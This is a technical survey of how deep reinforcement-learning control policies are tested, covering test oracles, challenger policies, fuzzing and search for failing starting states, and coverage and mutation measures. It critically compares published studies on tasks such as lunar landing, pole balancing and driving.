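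The researchers needed 50 runs to estimate each failure probability, so they also used a faster check that fixes the random seed and runs each situation once. With only one run, bad luck can look like a bug in the policy. For example, changing lanes may be the right decision even if another car happens to enter that lane under that seed. Such mistakes were rare for the lander, where estimating the failure probabilities confirmed 98% of the bugs found by the faster check.

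The method depends on the easier version really being easier. This is clear on the highway, because a driver who avoided the extra car can make the same decisions without it. It is less certain for the lander, because repeating the same engine firings over lower ground leaves the craft in the air. The lander therefore needs a different plan, and the extra height should give it time to carry one out, but the tester has to judge this without proof.

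This kind of comparison also misses any weakness that affects both versions. If the robot falls into a pit on both grids, the tester learns nothing, even though both falls were avoidable.

Later work has tried to avoid designing relaxations by hand. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) derive them from the written rules of a planning puzzle. Their program also calculates how much easier one state is than another. Suppose it proves that state t is at least 3 steps closer to the goal than state s. If the policy takes 10 steps from s, 7 must be enough from t. A policy that takes 9 steps from t therefore has a bug there, even though it took fewer steps than from s.

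Comparing each state with ten altered versions generally found fewer bugs than search did. A more elaborate method worked better. It stores the lowest known cost for each state and uses every new plan to update related states. Combined with search, it confirmed bugs in 58.1% of the tested states in a satellite-scheduling puzzle, compared with 54.5% for the best search method alone.

*MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) defines nine relations that do not depend on a particular task, each with a threshold for how far two runs may differ. It sets the thresholds using the current policy and deliberately damaged copies of it. The relations detected 84% of the damaged copies on average across three tasks. But the procedure assumes that the current policy is correct and chooses thresholds at which that policy raises no alarms. It can therefore help to check a later version, but cannot establish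 whether the current one has bugs.

### Training a challenger

Another approach is to look for a second policy that does better. In ordinary software, differential testing means giving the same input to two programs that should do the same job and investigating any difference. Two acceptable policies can act differently, so testers compare their results instead of their actions.

Training several good policies to compare takes a lot of computation, so *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses versions saved while the policy under test was still in training. An earlier version may handle some states better than the final one. The method can also switch between versions during a run, so a version that never reaches the goal on its own can still contribute a useful part of the plan.

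He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, instead train a new policy, called the challenger, on records from earlier tests. Their tool, DELTA, begins with two hours of automated safety testing and saves each state, action, reward and next state. It then trains the challenger by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded steps without new simulator runs.

During offline training, the challenger may overestimate the value of an action that never appears in the records, and it cannot try the action to correct the estimate. BCQ, the most successful of the three training algorithms that He and colleagues compared, deals with this by keeping the challenger's actions close to the recorded ones.

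It may seem odd that a policy trained on another's records could surpass it. But one recorded run may start well and end badly, while another does the reverse, and the challenger can learn from the good part of each. It also does not have to be better overall. DELTA runs both policies from the same start and reports a bug if

R(challenger) > R(policy) + δ

where R is the total reward for the run and δ is a margin that the tester can set. All the main experiments used δ = 0. For two hours, a fuzzing program looked for starts from which the challenger won. The table gives averages for the BCQ challengers on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and moving forward on one leg or two.

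| Task | Policy's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Starts reported as bugs | Groups of similar runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 105.6 | 4–100 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752.0 | 3–4 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450.0 | 55–279 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,738.8 | 57–1,030 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543.2 | 445–1,506 |

The average of 2,518 bugs per task counts starting states, many of which lead to nearly the same run. In MountainCar, the policy's runs from 3,752 reported starting states fell into only three or four groups. The last column gives ranges because the number of groups depends on how similar two runs had to be to share a group.

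DELTA also found 50.2% more bugs than the best competing method on each task, averaged over the five tasks. He and colleagues compared it with three fuzzing tools designed to find crashes, and gave each tool the same challenger as DELTA to decide what counted as a bug. The 50.2% therefore measures how well DELTA chooses starting states, and isn't evidence that a challenger is a better way to identify bugs than, for example, a relaxation.

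The zero margin makes the bug totals hard to interpret. MountainCar subtracts one point per time step, so the policy has a "bug" wherever the challenger reaches the hilltop even one step sooner. On average, the challenger was only 1.6 steps faster. In Hopper and Walker2D, rewards depend on speed and effort and can differ by tiny fractions of a point. Two equally good policies will rarely earn exactly the same reward, so each could beat the other from many starts. In Acrobot, the challenger produced the most reported bugs even though its average reward was slightly lower than the policy's.

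These reports are technically correct, because in a deterministic task a run with a higher reward proves that the policy could have done better, and Steinmetz and colleagues' definition also counts a gap of any size. But the totals don't show how many gaps are large enough to matter, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to rely on a robot. Requiring a margin of, say, ten steps in MountainCar would give a smaller and more useful number. Some of the gaps were evidently worth finding, since further training on the challenger's winning runs raised the policy's average reward on all five tasks.

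The total also depends on the challenger. In MountainCar, BCQ challengers revealed 3,752 bugs in a policy, while challengers trained by plain imitation revealed 1,243 in the same policy. A challenger's failure to win is weak evidence that the policy is nearly optimal, although He and colleagues suggest that it confirms this. The challenger learns only from what the policy did during safety testing, so it is unlikely to discover a much better way of doing the task if the policy never tried it. He and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a poorly trained challenger can miss bugs, and they describe their counts as a lower limit.

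One comparison per start is enough only if the same start always leads to the same run. The standard lander's engine thrust varies, so a challenger could win by luck. For such tasks, He and colleagues run each policy five times from every start and apply a statistical test at the 5% level. When they tried this on a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, DELTA reported 88 bugs instead of 1,739, about a twentyfold drop. Using ten runs per start instead of two would explain only a fivefold drop. The stricter test probably removed many small differences, although the policy and the task had also changed. Some of the 88 may still be false alarms, since a test at the 5% level will wrongly report about one in 20 starts from which the two policies are equally good.

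### Testing the training program on problems with known solutions

All these methods examine a finished policy. The program that trained it may also contain mistakes, which are easy to overlook because the program still runs and produces a policy. Zhang and colleagues test the training program by giving it problems for which they already know a good controller.

They construct these problems with Lyapunov stability theory, a branch of control theory. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy until it comes to rest at the bottom. A Lyapunov function is a similar quantity for other systems. It is calculated from the state and falls at every step as the system approaches its resting point.

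Zhang and colleagues use linear systems, in which the next state is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where x is the state, u is the controller's action, and A and B are fixed matrices. For a controller of the form u = −Kx, they solve the equation

(A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) − P + Q = 0

for P, where Q is a positive-definite matrix of their choice. If there is a positive-definite solution, the system is stable and V(x) = xᵀPx falls at every step. For example, take the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). Left alone, x grows by 20% per step. With the controller u = −0.7x, it halves at each step, so V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value.

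The test generates 20 random systems that have such a controller. Each system's reward is higher when V is low and the state is near the resting point. The training program receives the system and the reward but not the known controller. After the program trains a policy for each system, the test tries each policy from 800 random states and checks whether V falls after one step. A policy passes if V falls for a large enough share of the states, and the program passes if enough of its policies pass.

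To evaluate the test, Zhang and colleagues collected 112 versions of three widely used training programs and put mistakes into half of them. They tried 15 combinations of the two thresholds. On average, the test classified 75.2% of the versions correctly and detected 55.7% of the faulty ones. Three human judges, who looked at recorded runs from two standard tasks, classified 50% of the versions correctly, no better than guessing. This was partly because a version counted as faulty if any of its six runs looked abnormal, which led to many false alarms.

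The results depend heavily on the thresholds. The combination of thresholds with the best balance between missed faults and false alarms detected 45 of the 56 faulty versions, but it also rejected all 15 correct versions of one program, TD3. Fourteen of these were copies of the other one with harmless instructions added, so the 15 false alarms amount to one error. A more lenient combination raised no false alarms and detected 34 faulty versions.

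A passing result does not mean that a policy trained with the program is good, because the training may have been too short or the settings poor. The check would be hard to apply to a finished policy for a real task, because someone would first need a suitable Lyapunov function. An obvious choice, such as the distance to the goal, can be wrong. In MountainCar, the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill, so a good policy first backs it up the opposite slope. A test that required the distance to the hilltop to fall at every step would reject that policy.

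### When the reward is wrong

A reward-based oracle can give the wrong verdict if the reward leaves out something people care about. Suppose two policies both bring the lander to rest on the pad, but one fires the main engine for ten fewer frames and touches down harder. Each frame of firing loses 0.3 points, so if everything else earns the same, the harder landing scores 3 points more. If the challenger made the harder landing, DELTA would report the gentle one as a bug. Training the policy on the challenger's winning runs would then teach it to land harder.

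Eniser and colleagues' method ignores the reward and checks only whether the run failed, so it can expose avoidable crashes that a badly designed reward encouraged. But if the failure condition covers only crashes, the method misses landings hard enough to damage the craft. Steinmetz and colleagues let the tester choose an objective separate from the reward, so an engineer could add a limit on touchdown speed without retraining anything, but only if they think to include it.

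The Lyapunov test uses its own rewards, so it cannot detect a badly chosen reward. A training program can pass the test and then produce a policy that is very good at earning that reward.

He and colleagues treat reward design as a separate problem. They suggest adding any missing concern to the reward and rerunning DELTA, but someone has to notice the omission first. Watching the challenger's winning runs may help. If they look worse to a person than the runs they beat, the reward is probably at fault.

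## Searching for situations in which the controller fails

Someone must choose where a run starts before an oracle can judge it. Testers usually choose at random, according to Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, and this works badly on a good policy because nearly every run succeeds. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran four well-trained policies from 100,000 random starts each. The policies failed 226 times at balancing a pole on a cart, 164 times at landing a spacecraft, 112 times at making a humanoid robot walk and 56 times at driving an underpowered car up a hill.

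If a policy fails with probability p, random testing needs 1/p runs on average to find the first failure, which is about 1,800 runs for the car. A simple simulator finishes those in seconds, but *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single run can take tens of seconds in a more detailed one. At 30 seconds per run, finding the first failure takes 15 hours on average. An engineer who stops after 500 runs has about a 75% chance of seeing no failures, and may conclude that the policy is safer than it is.

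Search methods are designed to find failures in fewer runs. They differ in what they change between tests, what score guides them and what they return.

### Fuzzing the starting state

A fuzzer for ordinary software keeps a pool of inputs. It picks one, alters it slightly and runs the program. If the altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. Code coverage is no use for a typical policy network, which does the same arithmetic on every input. Counting active neurons is one substitute, but it has its own problems. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presents a fuzzer for policies that relies on two other signals, a fall in total reward and an unfamiliar sequence of states.

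MDPFuzz alters only the starting state, such as the positions of 100 vehicles in a driving simulator. Pang and colleagues did not change what the policy sees during a run, because a sudden change between two camera frames could not happen on a real road. They also found that isolated mistakes rarely cause a collision. When they forced a driving policy to steer hard left or right in 1% of the frames, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. When they did so in half the frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in one.

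In outline, the fuzzer works like this:

```
pool = random starting states, with their rewards and sensitivities
failures = empty list

while test budget remains:
    start = pick from pool, favouring high sensitivity
    new_start = start with a small random change
    reward, states = run the policy from new_start

    if the run crashed:
        add new_start to failures
    else if reward < reward of start
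         or states are unfamiliar:        # coverage guidance
        add new_start to pool

return failures
```

Sensitivity measures how much the total reward changes when the start shifts a little:

|r − r′| / ‖Δs‖

Here r and r′ are the rewards before and after the shift, and ‖Δs‖ is its size. If changing the lander's push by 10 units lowers the reward from 250 to 130, the sensitivity is 12. If the same change at another start alters the reward by only 5 points, the sensitivity is 0.5, so the fuzzer picks the first start 24 times as often.

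To decide whether a sequence of states is unfamiliar, MDPFuzz estimates how densely earlier runs cover that part of the state space. The Markov property lets it calculate the density of a whole sequence from single states and pairs of neighbouring states:

p(s₀, s₁, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

It estimates the two kinds of density with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped curves fitted to the data. If the result falls below a threshold, the sequence counts as new, and the program updates the curves so that similar sequences are less likely to count as new later. This takes 0.25 seconds however many sequences came before, whereas comparing a new sequence directly with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds.

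Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five policies: two that drove cars, one that avoided collisions between aircraft, one that moved a team of cooperating agents and one that walked on two legs. The average number of crashes it found ranged from 81 for the cooperating agents to 162 for one of the driving policies, which had crashed only once in two hours of random sampling. MDPFuzz found fewer crashes without the check for unfamiliar sequences, so Pang and colleagues concluded that this coverage guidance helps.

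### The replication of MDPFuzz

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) first tried to reproduce these results with the original code and found several bugs in it. In the task with cooperating agents, the program stored references to the starting states instead of copies, so the stored states changed during each run and the pool filled up with states from the ends of runs. In the walking task, about one alteration in five left the start unchanged.

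The comparison meant to show the value of coverage guidance also had a problem. The code included an unguided version for only one task, the walker, and that version still calculated the unfamiliarity scores before ignoring them. Those calculations would leave time for fewer tests within the 12-hour computing budget, and Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that this handicapped the unguided fuzzer in the original experiments.

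With the bugs fixed and the unnecessary calculation removed, the simpler fuzzer found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks Mazouni and Gotlieb tried, all except the driving simulator. When they left the bugs in the cooperating-agents task, MDPFuzz did better, as in the original paper, which suggests that the bugs were already there when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments.

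Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description and added a random baseline, which the original study lacked. They used seven tasks: the original four, pole balancing, the lander, and a taxi that collects passengers on a grid. They gave each method 5,000 tests, so slow calculations no longer reduced the number of tests. They repeated each experiment five times, or three times for the driving task.

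Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, and all three methods tied on the lander. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. It found 33% more in the driving simulator and 175% more in the aircraft task, although its results there varied widely between repeats. Coverage guidance more than doubled the total running time in every task except driving. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two settings, but none made the guidance worthwhile.

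One reason may be that the unfamiliarity score barely distinguishes one run from another. Mazouni and Gotlieb noticed that most of its values were close to either zero or infinity, which can happen when a formula multiplies hundreds of ratios. The analogy with software may also have a weakness. A new line of code may contain a bug that no earlier test could have reached, but a policy can enter unfamiliar states and handle them well. Starts that lead to such harmless states then fill the pool and take tests away from starts where the reward was falling. The replication is strong evidence against this measure of novelty, but other measures could still be useful.

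### Splicing recorded episodes together

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which alters whole episodes, each recorded as a list of states and actions. STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidate episodes, combines promising ones, makes small random changes and carries the best into the next generation.

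To combine two episodes, STARLA cuts both and swaps their endings. Cutting at arbitrary points would create impossible runs, such as a cart that jumps from one end of its track to the other. STARLA therefore cuts only where the policy assigns similar values to its actions in both episodes. Two states match if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the match is. With d = 1 and two actions, a state with values 4.2 and 7.9 matches one with values 4.7 and 7.3, because both pairs round up to 5 and 8.

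STARLA uses three scores to search for episodes with a low total reward, episodes that a classifier trained on earlier runs predicts will probably fail, and episodes in which the policy rated its two best actions almost equally. It saves time by rarely running the simulator during the search, but an episode it splices together may be one that the policy would never produce.

STARLA therefore replays the best episodes at the end. If the policy chooses a different action from the recorded one, STARLA gives it the recorded state instead of the actual one. If the policy still chooses a different action, STARLA discards the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that the two states are usually very similar and that real sensors are imprecise. But some of the failures may depend on the substitution and never occur when the policy receives the actual state.

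In the pole-balancing task, STARLA found 2,367 failures in 5,441 episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing. About a third of the random runs therefore failed, even though only running off the track counted as a failure and dropping the pole did not. The policy was weak, keeping the pole up for an average of 124 steps out of 200, so we can infer little from this result about testing a policy that fails once in 500 runs.

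STARLA's advantage also depends on whether the budget includes the 1,500 random episodes it starts with. Counting those episodes and their failures reduces the advantage from 32% to 25%, and from 19% to 11% on the hill-climbing car.

### Predicting failures before running the simulator

Each training episode usually has a different configuration, such as a new road or parking layout, and the training log records where the policy failed. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, uses this log to train a classifier that predicts from a configuration alone whether the policy will fail. The classifier is a surrogate, a fast model that replaces the simulator during the search.

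For example, a parking policy has to park a car in one of 20 spots. The configuration gives the target spot, the car's position and heading, and the occupied spots. Suppose the policy failed during training when another car stood beside the target, but can now handle that layout. Indago can start from the old failure and calculate which value most influences the predicted chance of failing. If this is the heading, the search changes it, perhaps until the car faces away from the target. The finished policy may be unable to turn around and park. Indago rejects impossible layouts, such as one with a parked car in the target spot, and sends only the most promising configuration to the simulator.

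Biagiola and Tonella tested Indago on parking, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. Indago found 50% more failures than the best earlier method, and the failing configurations were 78% more diverse. The earlier method also used a failure predictor, but it generated many random configurations and ran those it predicted were most likely to fail. The 50% therefore measures the benefit of using a predictor to guide a search instead of to rank random configurations. It does not measure the gain over plain random testing.

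The log describes earlier versions of the policy, which is a serious weakness. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 of the recorded parking configurations with the finished policy. It passed in 71 of the configurations that the log listed as failures, about 60% of those failures, and failed in 20 that the log listed as passes. Earlier studies had used the old labels to judge how well a surrogate predicted failures.

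A search that starts from recorded failures can also return one of them unchanged, which would inflate a simple count of new failures. Xu and colleagues therefore count only failures whose configurations do not match any logged failure.

Their own tool, DreamTest, replaces the classifier with a world model, a network that predicts what the policy will observe and do at each step. For each candidate configuration, it generates several imaginary episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. The table shows how many new failures each method found when allowed to send 50 configurations to the simulator. The surrogate figures are for groups of ten models, each paired with its most successful search program.

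| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Self-driving car | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. On the parking task, random testing and MDPFuzz each found an average of 0.5 failures. The small budget probably explains much of MDPFuzz's poor result, since it learns from its own runs and Mazouni and Gotlieb had given it 1,000 runs just to fill its pool.

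### Searching for different kinds of failure

Many of the crashes a search finds may be versions of the same crash, which does little to help an engineer work out what is wrong with a policy. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) therefore gives Indago a second objective, to find configurations that differ from one another, although different configurations can still lead to the same behaviour.

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) instead looked for differences in what the policy does. They used quality-diversity search, which finds many good solutions that work in different ways. One such method, MAP-Elites, sorts runs into a grid. For the lander, the axes are the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. Each of the 2,500 cells keeps the start that led to the lowest reward among its runs, and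 the search creates new tests by altering the stored starts. It returns the whole grid, from which the tester picks out the failures.

With 5,000 tests, MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failures than random testing on the lander, 30% more on the two-legged walker and 12% more on the taxi. On the lander, its failures also filled 189% more cells. On the other two tasks, they filled about as many cells as those from random testing.

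How diverse these failures are depends on the measure. The lander's final states after a failure were up to 30% less spread out than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the terrain while moving towards the pad. An engineer could reasonably count these failures as one fault or several.

Novelty Search ignores the reward and looks only for new behaviour. On the walker, it found between about 20% fewer and 90% more failures than random testing, depending on which two features of the walk defined "behaviour". MAP-Elites was more stable and beat random testing with all four pairs of features. This is some evidence that searching for novelty works best when combined with a score that guides the search towards failure.

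### Starting with the hardest versions of the task

Low reward is a poor guide to failures when a policy almost always succeeds. In pole balancing, every successful run earns the same reward, so a fuzzer cannot tell a narrow success from a comfortable one. Lin and colleagues' method, Prior Random Testing, uses a person's judgment about which starts are hardest instead of the reward. For example, a strong initial push makes landing harder, and a pole that is already tilting is harder to balance. For the underpowered car, they chose a start at rest near the bottom of the valley.

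Testing only the hardest starts can miss failures, because a policy may pass a hard test and fail an easier one, as Eniser and colleagues showed in their work on relaxations. Prior Random Testing therefore also spreads its tests evenly. Suppose a start is a number between 0 and 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method next tries a value at or near 1, because 1 is 0.3 from the nearest test, farther than any other value. It then tries a value near 0.5, the middle of the largest gap, which is 0.2 from the nearest test.

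This rule favours the ends of the range, which suits the lander because the strongest pushes are at the ends. For the car, the tester rearranges the scale so that the method favours the middle. When a start consists of several numbers, the method chooses them one at a time. For each number, it looks for a gap among the earlier tests that are close to the values already chosen. It can produce the whole list of tests without running the policy.

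Lin and colleagues measured how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 attempts:

| Method | Pole on cart | Lander | Car on hill | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. On the humanoid task, its advantage over MAP-Elites was not statistically significant. MDPFuzz ran without coverage guidance on that task because analysing a single run would have taken about nine minutes.

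MDPFuzz did best on the car, where low-reward starts surround the failures and lead the search towards them, but its total number of runs leaves out 2,000 successful random runs that it received in advance. With them, the total would be about 2,100, nearly as many as random testing needed. Prior Random Testing needed no such preparation, and it did reasonably well on the car even though the tester's guess was slightly wrong, as the failures were to one side of the valley floor.

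The lander result also needs some caution, because Lin and colleagues allowed pushes of up to 1,500 units in each direction, while the standard simulator stops at 1,000. They checked that the hardest starts could be solved, so the policy was at fault when it failed. But a method that begins at the edge of this larger range may first find failures that would never occur in ordinary episodes.

### Do failing starts cluster?

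Software testers often assume that failing inputs lie close together, but this isn't always true. If a program wrongly rejects customers over 65, it fails for every age above 65, and one test at 70 reveals the bug. But a function that computes the number of days in February without the 400-year leap-year rule fails for 1600, 2000 and 2400, and gives correct answers for all the years in between.

If failures cluster, a tester should look far from tests that passed and close to tests that failed. Adaptive random testing does the first, and many fuzzers do the second.

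To see whether policies fit the assumption, Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of nine policies, three each for the pole, lander and car tasks. They trained the policies with eight algorithms in all and ran up to 100,000 tests on each policy. Some failures formed solid blocks in the regions that people had judged hardest, while others were isolated points scattered among successful starts. The blocks appeared in similar places for policies trained with different algorithms, which suggests that they come mainly from the task.

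Mazouni and Gotlieb's map of a lander policy also shows clusters of failures. They tested four million evenly spaced pushes, and about 0.5% led to failure. The failures were especially dense where the push was strongly down and to the right, the same weakness Gross and colleagues had found in their lander policy.

The assumption therefore holds fairly well for these small tasks, but clustered failures help a search only if it can find a cluster. On this same lander policy, both fuzzers did no better than random testing. The reward may have led them in the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues found that, on their own lander policy, many safe landings from the middle of the range earned low rewards, so a fuzzer following the reward could waste its tests there. The fuzzers may also have had a small advantage that the experiment could not detect, because 5,000 random tests of the policy they tested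 would produce only about 25 failures.

The isolated points are harder to explain. Neighbouring starts usually lead to similar runs, but a tiny difference can grow over hundreds of steps, for example if it changes which of the lander's legs touches the ground first. Some points may also be due to the choice of random seed. Lin and colleagues ran every test with the same seed, and a different one might turn an isolated failure into a success.

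Nobody has mapped the failures of the humanoid in this way. Its starting state consists of 47 numbers, so trying every combination of just two values for each would take about 140 trillion tests. Lin and colleagues did plot its failures against two of the numbers at a time and found that the failures formed groups. But they chose the most clustered of 1,081 plots, and at least one of that many would probably show groups by chance. The evidence that failures cluster is weakest for complicated robots, and those are the robots for which testers most need a shortcut.

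### Why failure counts are hard to compare

The results from four of these studies show how little a count means without its context.

| Study | Task | Budget | Random testing | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Driving | 12 hours | Not tested | 162 crashes |
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Pole on cart | 5,441 runs | 1,789 failures | 2,367 failures |
| Xu and colleagues | Parking | 50 runs | 0.5 new failures | 14.5 new failures |
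| Lin and colleagues | Pole on cart | Until first failure | 492 runs | 63 runs |

Comparing methods on a fixed number of hours makes the result depend on the computer and favours methods that do little calculation between runs. Using a fixed number of runs instead leaves out that calculation, along with any runs a method needed before the official count began.

The policy makes an even larger difference. Two of the studies in the table used pole balancing, but random testing found a failure in about one run in three for Zolfagharian and colleagues and one in 440 for Lin and colleagues. The studies also defined failure differently, but the policy tested by Lin and colleagues failed far less often even though they counted dropped poles. A method that improves on random testing by 32% when failures are common may be useless when they are rare.

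Near-duplicates can also inflate a total, as they did in He and colleagues' count for the underpowered car. Xu and colleagues round the numbers in each failure's configuration to four decimal places and count the failure as new if it differs from every recorded failure, even in one number. On the parking task, starting the policy's own car a millimetre further forward could produce a new failure by this rule. To allow for this, they also sort the failures into groups of similar runs and report how many groups each method reached, repeating this for every number of groups from 2 to 40. A long list of failures also does not show how many of them a better policy could have avoided.

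The same method can give contradictory results on what looks like the same task. In the quality-diversity study, MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures than random testing on the taxi task. In the replication, which shares several authors with that study, MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing on a taxi grid of the same size, also with 5,000 tests. The studies used separately trained taxi policies, and the replication used a rewritten version of the fuzzer, so either difference could explain the contradiction.

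Mazouni and Gotlieb call for a shared framework with standard tasks and measures. It would also need to include the trained policies, because retraining with the same algorithm can produce a policy that fails in different situations.

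## How much a passed test suite shows

If the lander policy passes every test in a suite, it may be reliable, or the tests may have missed its weaknesses. Programmers address the same doubt about ordinary software in several ways. They measure how much of the program the tests ran, deliberately add bugs to it and count how many the tests catch, or run the program many times under normal conditions and calculate how often it could still fail.

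### Coverage of code and of neurons

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. The faulty February function has five statements:

```python
def february_days(year):
    if year % 4 != 0:
        return 28
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return 28
    return 29
```

Tests for 2023 and 2024 run four of the five statements, so coverage is 80%. They miss the second `return 28`, which gives the wrong answer for 2000. Low coverage is a useful warning because a test cannot reveal a mistake in a line it never runs. High coverage is less informative, since adding a test for 1900 raises coverage to 100% and all three tests pass, but the function is still wrong for 2000.

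A policy network does the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test already gives full code coverage. A gentle descent and a steep tilt differ only in the numbers that pass through the network.

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is a unit of the network that combines many inputs into one output. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the suite:

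coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for some test input / all neurons

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) sets out the reasoning that running more statements makes a test more likely to hit a mistake, and that activating more neurons should do the same.

The analogy between neuron coverage and statement coverage is weak, though. A statement that doesn't run has no effect on the result, but an inactive neuron can cause a failure if the lander needed its signal to choose the right engine. A neuron only has to exceed the threshold once to count as covered, and its effect on the action depends on the size of its output and on the other neurons' activity at the time.

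Neuron coverage can also be very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all of a network's neurons, and adds that unusual behaviour can still occur after coverage reaches 100%. A lander episode of 300 steps gives the network 300 inputs, so one uneventful landing might cover most of the policy's neurons.

The share of neurons a test suite covers depends partly on the network, not only on the tests. Pei and colleagues found that the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

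Researchers have proposed finer measures, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. One records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides it into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, tests that produce outputs of 1, 1.5 and 9 cover two of its five sections. Another measure counts outputs outside the training range. These measures are harder to satisfy, but a suite that satisfies them is not necessarily better at finding failures. A study of image classifiers states its main finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

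In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber (2024) tested an agent that plays *Super Mario Bros.* They learned a Markov decision process that models the game, used it to choose test cases in different ways, and compared the test suites by failures found and neurons activated. Well-chosen tests found more failures but did not necessarily have high neuron coverage. The result covers only one agent in one game, but it agrees with earlier studies they mention, in which raising neuron coverage did not always help and sometimes did harm. Keeping only the tests that activate new neurons could therefore discard tests that find failures.

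### Coverage of states

A tester can instead measure which situations the tests reached. For the lander, the tester could divide each of the six continuous measurements into ten intervals. Combining these with the two leg contacts, each on or off, gives 10⁶ × 4, or 4 million, possible combinations, called cells. A suite of 5,000 runs with 300 steps each passes through 1.5 million states, so it can reach at most 37.5% of the cells. It will reach far fewer because the craft often stays in the same cell for several steps.

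The advantage over neuron coverage is that an engineer can understand the gaps. If no test has put the craft in a steep left tilt near the ground, the engineer can write one that does. In neuron coverage, a gap might be that a particular neuron never exceeded 0.25, and an engineer wouldn't know what test to write to fill it.

But a coverage percentage requires a total, and the total here is unclear. A programmer can count the statements in a function, but many of the lander's 4 million cells are physically impossible, such as those with a leg on the ground and the craft at the top of the screen, and counting the reachable ones is hard. Coverage also depends on cell size. Halving every interval multiplies the number of cells by 64, so the same suite has much lower coverage.

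Favouring unfamiliar states also did not help MDPFuzz find more failures in the replication. State coverage is therefore most useful as a list of the cells that no test reached. An engineer can search that list for situations that matter and ignore the coverage percentage.

### Planting mistakes to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes in a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate mistake, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite detects, or "kills", a mutant if a test that passed on the original program fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite detects.

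The corrected February function, with its rule for years divisible by 400, can be tested on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A mutant that checks whether the year is divisible by 5 instead of 4 fails the test for 2024. A mutant that replaces 400 with 500 passes all four tests, because 2000 is also divisible by 500. The programmer can see from this surviving mutant that the suite needs another test, such as one for 1600.

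A test suite's score for catching planted mistakes is informative only if those mistakes resemble real ones. Earlier tools for reinforcement learning made changes such as removing a neuron from a trained network. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) object that no record of real faults supports such changes. Their tool, muPRL, instead puts mistakes into the training set-up and trains a new policy.

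Thomas and colleagues studied which mistakes people make by collecting 1,120 bug reports, code changes and similar items from 43 GitHub projects, along with 1,667 posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded irrelevant items, and two people labelled each remaining item by fault. Even with a developer's own description, the labellers often disagreed at first about what the fault was. Their agreement was initially 0.546, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.926 after they met to discuss their differences.

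The taxonomy by Thomas and colleagues lists 48 types of fault in eight groups. One type is starting every training episode in the same state, so that the policy never learns to handle other states. Others are stopping training too early, exploring too little and failing to mark the end of an episode correctly. An earlier taxonomy by Nikanjam and colleagues, based on 761 items, mostly covered mistakes in writing a training algorithm from scratch. Thomas and colleagues concentrated on developers who use an existing, reliable algorithm.

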